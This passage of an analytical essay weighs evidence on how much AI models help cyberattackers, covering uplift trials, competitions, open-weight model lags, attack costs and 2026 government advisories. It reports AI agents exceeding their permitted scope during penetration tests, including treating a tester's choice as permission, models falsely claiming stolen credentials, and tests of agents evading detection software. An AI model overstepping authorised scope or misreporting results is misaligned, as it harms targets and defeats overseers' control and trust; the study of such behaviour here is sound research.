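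Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The difference between skills and motivation matters for the threat, because a trial measures only people who have already agreed to take part. Outside a trial, AI could also lead more people to try an attack, or to persist after their first failure.

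Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the actual speed-up for novices could be larger than 2.2-fold.

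The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured uplift from the models as their developers offered them, including the time lost to refusals. Someone using a model without those safeguards might have gained more.

### Why an 18-point gain can miss significance

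In a small trial, chance can fairly easily produce a gap as large as 18 points. Suppose 40 novices work without AI and 40 with it, and 20% of the first group and 38% of the second complete the chain. These numbers are not RAND's, but dividing 157 people equally between two skill levels and two conditions would make groups of about 40.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people. For two groups of size *n* with success rates *p* and *q*, it is

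√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n] = √[(0.20 × 0.80)/40 + (0.38 × 0.62)/40] ≈ 0.099,

or 9.9 percentage points. The gap of 18 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually require 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing so large a gap in either direction if AI made no difference. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 37.5 points. The data would be compatible with no benefit, but also with AI nearly tripling the success rate.

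"Not significant" is therefore a much weaker statement than "no effect". Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. If the true rates were 20% and 38%, a trial with 40 people per group would have a power of only about 44%, so it would miss the effect more often than it found it. Trials usually aim for 80%. The group sizes needed to reach that are:

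| True success rates | Standard of evidence | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 38% | 5% | about 96 |
| 20% and 38% | 0.5% | about 163 |
| 20% and 25% | 5% | about 1,090 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter 0.5% standard for new claims about the effects of AI. One reason for strictness is that researchers often test many outcomes. Testing three attack chains at two skill levels involves six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

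Showing that novices gained more than technical participants takes even more data, because it means comparing two uncertain gains. If the technical participants improved from 50% to 55%, again with 40 people in each group, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger, with a standard error of about 15 points on that difference. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence on this question as limited. Their trial does not establish that novices gain more, though the pattern is plausible because beginners have more to learn.

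Recruiting a thousand novices for a day of hacking would be expensive. Recording each participant's progress in more detail is a cheaper way to gain statistical power. If the only outcome measured is a finished chain, a participant who completes seven of eight questions counts as a failure, just like one who completes none.

### Partial progress by "script kiddies"

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, an ICLR 2026 study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used such a finer measure. The researchers designed eight attack tasks that a script kiddie, an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's code, might attempt. They divided each task into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They compared novices who had code from language models with novices who had only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts in total.

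Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so this is better evidence of some uplift than the completion rates in RAND's trial. But it includes gains as small as 0.16 steps, which would hardly matter to a victim.

A second analysis treated each of the eight tasks as a separate small experiment. It estimated a 59% probability that a randomly chosen novice with the code would get further than one without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval was 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the code made no difference.

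Among people who tried tasks both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers when working with the code. The code may not explain all of this gain. People who score badly once have often been unlucky and tend to score better next time, so if the researchers identified the weaker performers by their scores without the code, some of them would have improved anyway.

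Because each step looked harmless by itself, the models rarely refused these requests. Participants in RAND's trial met refusals much more often. But the step-by-step requests came from researchers who already had a plan, and working out the plan is a large part of an attack. Che and colleagues therefore mainly measured how much AI helps novices carry out an attack that somebody else has designed. Their models were from mid-2025, as were most of RAND's.

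### Teams that chose to use AI

Much larger numbers come from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not. Its briefing for security managers, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high and that 87 of the 120 solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 441 of the 958 others.

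The company calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but its account describes no random assignment. Teams with AI had decided to enter that way and had connected an agent to the competition. They may have been more experienced or more committed than the average team without AI, many of which solved nothing. In such data,

observed gap = uplift + difference the teams would have shown without AI.

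NeuroGrid provides only the left-hand side. The second term on the right could be large, and it could be negative if the strongest hackers preferred to compete unaided. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so some very strong teams competed without AI. More teams would narrow the margin of error on the gap but would not separate the two terms on the right.

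The 3.2 is also easy to misread because of how Hack The Box calculated it. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the other teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and other teams 20%, and the rates on a much harder challenge are 5% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, but AI teams would have solved only about 2.2 times as many challenges per team as the others.

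Hack The Box reports that the advantage from AI shrank from 3.2-fold among all teams to 1.69-fold among the top 5%, and infers that AI helps elite teams less. But it sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI could have improved. An average team that reached the top 5% with AI would count as elite, alongside teams that got there unaided. Selecting teams with similar results also tends to shrink the measured advantage. To learn how uplift varies with skill, the organisers would have needed to measure skill before the competition.

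Sources disagree on whether the AI teams were faster. The briefing reports that, among teams that solved a challenge, AI teams were 43% faster by median time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, adds that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Part of the disagreement may arise because a few very slow teams can raise the average time without changing the median. As in RAND's trial, the times cover only those who succeeded, so NeuroGrid is weak evidence about speed either way.

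Hack The Box sells training, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies need staff who can work with AI. That is a reason for caution, but even an organiser with no such interest could not have measured uplift from these teams.

### The same attacks for under $20

RAND's trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran the trial's challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's human participants had up to eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

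The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. This is a reasonable inference, but the retest did not include novices. A beginner might not notice that a process was stuck, or might be put off by a command-line program. These obstacles are probably small, because a chatbot can explain both.

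The new models were also more capable than the chatbots used in the trial, and they could run commands themselves, whereas trial participants had carried out the chatbots' suggestions by hand. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change. In at least one case, an agent benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money, so the reported costs may be slightly lower than those of an attack started from scratch.

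An agent that needs so little help changes what an uplift figure means. Suppose it completes a certain attack 90% of the time no matter who starts it. A novice who would never succeed alone gains 90 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 80% of the time gains 10. Neither contributes anything to the attack, so the difference reflects only what they could do before. Uplift is still the right measure of how much more dangerous the novice has become, but it no longer describes a collaboration. Testing the agent alone would predict how often the attack succeeds just as well, and would cost much less.

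A second quantity then becomes useful:

human contribution = result of person with AI − result of AI alone

If this is near zero, researchers can save the expense of recruiting people. If it is negative, the person is holding the agent back.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 competitors an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages. Many people handed whole tasks to the assistant as the competition went on, but beginners often wrote vague prompts, left out necessary context, or repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. Competitors with little hacking knowledge but much AI experience did well, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges.

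Tang and colleagues also ran four kinds of autonomous agent on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. It wrote its own prompts and gathered its own context, so it avoided the beginners' mistakes. Picking the best of 12 afterwards somewhat overstates the agents' performance. The study also could not measure uplift, because every human participant had the assistant. But the result suggests that a chatbot trial partly measures how well people write prompts, and that an agent that needs only a goal would help the same people more.

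A person still chooses the victim, pays for the model and decides what to do with stolen data. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describe how AI might also help by teaching. They followed one undergraduate, a co-author with no hacking experience, who used an agent on practice challenges over almost a year. They report that the agent gave the student structure and an overview of unfamiliar work. A single case cannot provide an estimate of uplift, but a one-day trial would miss skills that people build gradually.

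### Forty testers on one company network

The best recent evidence on skilled people comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience, paired those with similar backgrounds, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Pairing makes a small trial more informative because it largely cancels out differences in experience.

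Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of a simulated company network, starting with only an entry address and a list of permitted targets. One part of the network faced the internet, and testers could reach the three internal parts only by breaking through it. The testers with AI used Claude Code, running on the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran the same agent alone once, with the same time limit and rules.

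Two experts gave every confirmed finding from 1 to 8 points for severity, as in the ARTEMIS study. A third settled disagreements.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Had a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
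| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The member of the pair with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be

2 × (190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get 18, 19 or 20 heads in 20 tosses, and the 2 allows for a split in the other direction. The result easily meets even the 0.5% standard. The gap in access to internal machines, 65% against 15%, is also about 3.8 standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent. Twenty people per group were enough because the effects were large.

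Although most of these testers had substantial experience, they gained far more than the technical participants in RAND's trial. The two results are compatible because the testers had an agent that could run commands, while RAND's participants had chatbots. The testers' network also had 128 known findings, which left even good testers plenty of room to improve, whereas RAND's participants either completed a chain or did not.

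Individual scores also varied widely. The highest, 158, went to a tester without AI, while the best with AI was 135. Testers without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, including one rated critical. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with AI, 12 got in through the same web application. Two testers without AI broke in through a network gateway, which no tester with AI did. Attackers who use the same model may therefore tend to try the same routes.

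The AI group's additional findings also required more checking. Reviewers rejected 105 of the group's 411 findings, or about 26%, compared with about 27 of 139, or 19%, for the others. Many of the rejected findings lacked evidence or repeated another finding. The extra use of AI cost only about 5% as much as the testers' pay, but that figure excludes the reviewers' time.

Four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's 505 out-of-scope actions, and 11 others took at least one. The agent sometimes discovered a forbidden part of the network and started testing it without being asked. In one case it proposed a forbidden target and treated the tester's selection of that option as permission. Having a person present was therefore not a reliable safeguard. A criminal has no permitted scope, so these actions would not reduce the uplift that AI gives an attacker.

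The agent alone scored 76, about 10 points more than the average for testers who used it. But it never got into the internal network, whereas 13 of the 20 testers with AI did. It kept working on one web application, where it collected valid findings. One tester in the same situation noticed that progress had stalled and sent the agent to a different application, which led to the internal machines. Another rejected the agent's conclusion that it had run out of options, and the next round of exploration succeeded, while a third accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

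The testers contributed judgement about where to spend the remaining time, most of which was not reflected in the total score. It is uncertain how much that judgement would add with other agents. One failed run is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0% to 97.5%, so the agent might have got in on a second try. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also used only one model, chosen partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the whole Zero Energy network without help, so a stronger agent might well have reached the internal machines here too, and the testers could then have added much less.

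## What the test results say about real attacks

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network for a median of $168 a run. It does not follow that real companies will suffer more attacks, or worse ones. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Real targets are enough like the tests.
2. Attackers can get the model, or another one as good.
3. An attack costs them less than they expect to gain.
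4. The step that AI makes easier is the one that was holding them back.

For example, even a high test score has no effect on crime if attackers cannot get the model. The premises about access and cost are now well supported. Whether the other two hold depends on the attacker and the target.

### Real targets and test targets

No security team was watching when agents attacked The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Some other tests include a defence that can catch the attacker. A simulated defender cut GPT-4's success on Rigaki and colleagues' larger network from 100% to 50%. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes tests with working detection software, in which an agent was told to search or encrypt a large file system without setting off the detector. In some versions the agent could see how the detector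 worked.

| Task and detector | Success with the detector visible | Success with it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Search, detector that watches running programs | 50% | 5% |
| Encrypt, detector that watches running programs | 44% | 10% |
| Search, the security product Wazuh | 10% | 10% |

The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the rates are only of historical interest. But the agent averaged about 25 tries per challenge, so the drop from 50% to 5% is too large to be chance. A real attacker often doesn't know what detection a company uses, so a test that reveals it may overstate the attacker's chances.

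All these defences are automatic. A security team can also cut off a machine, change a password in the middle of an attack, or watch the intruder to learn what they want. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy shows how well an agent copes with these responses. GPT-6 Astra avoided detection in only 52% of Irregular's short challenges, so a team would probably get some warning.

Real companies can also be easier to attack than the tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Two of the three victims in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. The organisations clearly had weaker defences than Zero Energy, but they are not a random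 sample.

An attacker who will take any victim does not need the typical company to resemble the test. If an agent can break into a share *s* of companies and the attacker tries *N* of them,

expected victims = N × s.

A criminal who doesn't care which companies he robs could use an agent that works against only one in 200 and would still find about 50 victims among 10,000. A test on a weakly defended network is informative about this kind of crime because such networks are the ones the agent will breach. A spy who wants the designs of one well-guarded laboratory cannot choose an easier victim, so it matters much more that the test had no security team defending the network.

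### Access to the models

The developer of a closed model can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often modify it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. How soon criminals get a given capability without safeguards therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI paired each open-weight model with the closed model whose results it matched, then counted the months between their release dates.

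| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks, and the "4 to 7 months" figure applies only to the best open-weight model. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. It may also have slightly overestimated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

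In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on ranges with stronger security, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, between about March and June 2027. That forecast rests on only a handful of comparisons. Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploit on ExploitBench also suggests that the lag can differ between skills.

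Criminals can sometimes misuse closed models instead of waiting for open weights. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the company's report by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The count shows that misuse was common, but it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so the amount that went undetected is unknown.

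### The price of an attempt and the price of a success

AISI also reported that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

The $1.19 is easy to misread because it is the price of an attempt. What matters to an attacker is

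cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

Low token prices don't make a successful attack cheap if the model never finishes one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled with 21 steps left, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far. The $46 and the $1.19 therefore paid for unfinished attacks.

A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, the closed model it matched, on work it can do reliably.

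By December, each successful complete attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). That is less than the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used as a professional tester's rate. If the model did far worse outside the tests and got into only one company in 100, at $42 per attempt, each victim would cost $4,200 in computing. A criminal would still have to pay for servers, turn the stolen data into money and avoid arrest, but the cost of computing would no longer be a serious obstacle for anyone who expects tens of thousands of dollars from a victim.

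### Which step was the bottleneck?

Cheap, capable attack software makes little difference if attackers were held back by something else. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore built a framework for assessing which phase of an attack AI makes cheaper, and whether that phase was a bottleneck, meaning a stage where attackers struggle to get further.

The framework uses a standard division of an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, preparing the attack code, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, keeping contact with the captured machine, and finally doing what the attacker came for, such as stealing data. For each phase, analysts estimate four kinds of cost to a human attacker:

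- the time it takes
- the labour it needs
- the expertise it requires
- the difficulty of repeating it against many targets

Rodriguez and colleagues then test how far an AI model reduces these costs in the phases that matter most, and combine the results into one score. They compare this to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical purchases. Their framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks, such as phishing, malware and the use of unknown flaws. Google's threat analysts had recorded more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the researchers chose the basket partly from these.

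The furniture shop shows why the phase matters. Suppose an attack takes a criminal 100 hours: 10 to find a weakness, 40 to exploit it, 30 to reach the order database and 20 to sell the data. If a phase takes up a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster,

new total = old total × (1 − f + f/k).

Making exploitation ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 64, so the criminal can attack about 1.6 times as many shops. If AI makes the first three phases ten times faster, the total falls to 28 hours. Even if those phases took no time, selling the data would take 20 hours, so the criminal could attack at most five times as many shops as before.

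This sum leaves out attackers who could not do some phase at all. A beginner who can't exploit the weakness could never complete the attack alone, but can if AI does that one step. Rodriguez and colleagues call this capability uplift, as distinct from throughput uplift, which gives more speed and scale to people who could already attack.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, and the model solved 12. It solved 40% of those on avoiding detection and covering tracks, 30% on writing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The paper concluded that the AI of the time helped attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not let them do anything disruptive, and that other evaluations had covered stealth too little.

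The scores have become outdated faster than the framework. Exploitation was the model's weakest skill in early 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview was writing complete exploits for Chrome's hardened V8 engine. The solve rates were also an imperfect measure of an attacker's time and money, because a solved challenge doesn't show how much of either an attacker would save, and a phase with a high solve rate may just have had easier challenges. The researchers suggest that the stealth tasks had a higher success rate partly because they needed fewer steps in a row without a mistake.

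Attackers also differ in what limits them. A gang that relies on stolen passwords and unpatched software doesn't need new exploits, so the advances on ExploitBench may matter little to it at first. An intelligence service already employs people who write exploits. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that China had kept access to large parts of US critical infrastructure for years without AI.

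### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions.

Some security researchers doubted how much this proved. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers had used, so outsiders could not check the account or look for the same intruders in their own systems. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has some interest in showing that the model is capable and that the company polices it well. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude's output sometimes included claims to have obtained credentials that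 did not work, the same fault that Yu, Li and colleagues found in their tests.

These doubts apply more to novelty than to autonomy. Nothing in Anthropic's account required a new kind of attack. But if the agent's reported 80% to 90% share of the work refers to working time, the same operators could have run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided that human time was the limiting factor. "Work" could equally mean the number of commands, in which case an agent could reach that share by issuing thousands of trivial commands without saving people much time.

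### The rise in late 2026

For most of 2026, officials expected AI to increase attacks but had not yet seen it happen. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities found.

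Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did report a change. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds built for authorised testing that attackers have taken over. The centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named six frameworks, with ARTEX the most prominent, and said the attacks were cheap largely because attackers combined such frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This is direct evidence for the premises about access and cost.

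In the same post, the NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It credited the frameworks with speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low running costs. Their activity was noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

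CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, came to the same view. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It adds that the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, without changing the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Swiss, Italian and German authorities issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

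On 5 December the FBI followed with a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI. The warning dates the campaigns to at least October and describes the attacks as "largely automated". The agents quickly adjust failed requests, use credentials as soon as they find them, and chain several minor configuration errors together until they have administrative control. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the FBI published about 100 network addresses linked to the activity, so companies can check their own records.

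Skilled people could always chain faults this way, as in the example of the shop's old publishing program and its reused password, but vulnerability scanners could not. The weaknesses and techniques are therefore "not novel", but a criminal who lacked the skill to connect two small faults can now pay for an agent that does it. The official descriptions support a large gain in throughput and probably some gain in capability for less skilled attackers. They contain no sign of attacks that skilled people could not already carry out.

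None of the agencies has published numbers showing how large the change is. CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), and the FBI named no victims or suspects. Officials blamed technical faults for most of the autumn's widespread US outages (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A rise in AI-assisted attacks could also partly reflect attackers switching tools. If a gang that used to make 100 attacks a month by hand now makes 100 with ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks have risen by 100 a month, but the total is unchanged. The total has probably risen too, because the frameworks are cheap and fast, but the warnings do not show by how much.

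These attacks also seem to be only partly autonomous. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. It also reports that attackers were abusing ARTEX, an open-source tool, within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and about 90% of them first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies.

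A week after calling the attacks familiar, the NCSC published another post, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two posts are consistent if the first describes the tools criminals were using that autumn and the second describes the best models at the time. Criminals mostly had cheap open models, which trail the best models by several months, so attacks in November 2026 are better evidence about the models of the previous spring than about GPT-6.2 Astra.

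The record so far also matches the NCSC's forecasts. In 2025 it predicted that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by then. AI is already helping attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and none of the attacks officials have described was both advanced and fully automated. Zero Energy suggests, however, that limits in the models' abilities are no longer the reason such attacks haven't appeared.

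### DeepExploit and crime

All five frameworks that CISA names run on language models. Its advisory gives no example of criminals using an RL tool such as DeepExploit, which has been available since 2018. Criminals may have used one unnoticed, because a victim would find it hard to tell whether a neural network or a person chose a Metasploit exploit.

The bottleneck framework suggests why such tools would have appealed to few criminals. DeepExploit needed set-up and training, and the step it saved was already easy, because a criminal could choose an exploit by looking up the software's version or trying every exploit that might fit. Criminals would still have had to carry out the harder parts of the attack.

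### What defenders gain

Tests that include only an attacker don't measure how much the same model helps defenders. Mozilla made 271 fixes to Firefox with one model's help, an early sign of how large that benefit might be. By November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was saying that big technology companies fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates.

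Many organisations install them late. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that they must apply quickly, as The Record reports. Each patch also shows attackers where a flaw was. Counting from the day the patch comes out,

days exposed = day the company installs it − day attackers have an exploit,

or zero if the company installs it first. Suppose AI shortens the time to write an exploit from 20 days to one:

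| Company installs the patch | Exposed before | Exposed now |
|---|---|---|
| On day 7 | 0 days | 6 days |
| On day 90 | 70 days | 89 days |

These numbers are invented to illustrate why faster patching by software makers doesn't automatically protect their customers. If nobody else knew about the flaw, the slow company may be in more danger for a while after the patch is released than before. Both companies eventually benefit because the flaw is permanently fixed.

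Defenders also can't let agents act as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, partly because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent crashes the shop's server can move on to the next shop, but the owner loses a day's sales if the shop's own agent mistakes a busy Saturday for an attack and shuts down the website. The FBI recommends letting software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines immediately, with people reviewing the decision afterwards.

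Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring defences by how much they raise an attacker's costs in each phase. A test could go further by giving both sides the same model and letting the defender search the network for weaknesses and fix them before the attack. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the systems were behind on updates, so its results are a reasonable guide to companies a couple of months late with patches, but a poorer one to companies that use AI to find their own weaknesses.

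For now, many useful defences need no AI. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For the furniture shop, that means updating the publishing program and giving the file server its own password. Defenders have less time than they did in 2018, because a forgotten credential that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now, according to the NCSC, be found in minutes.
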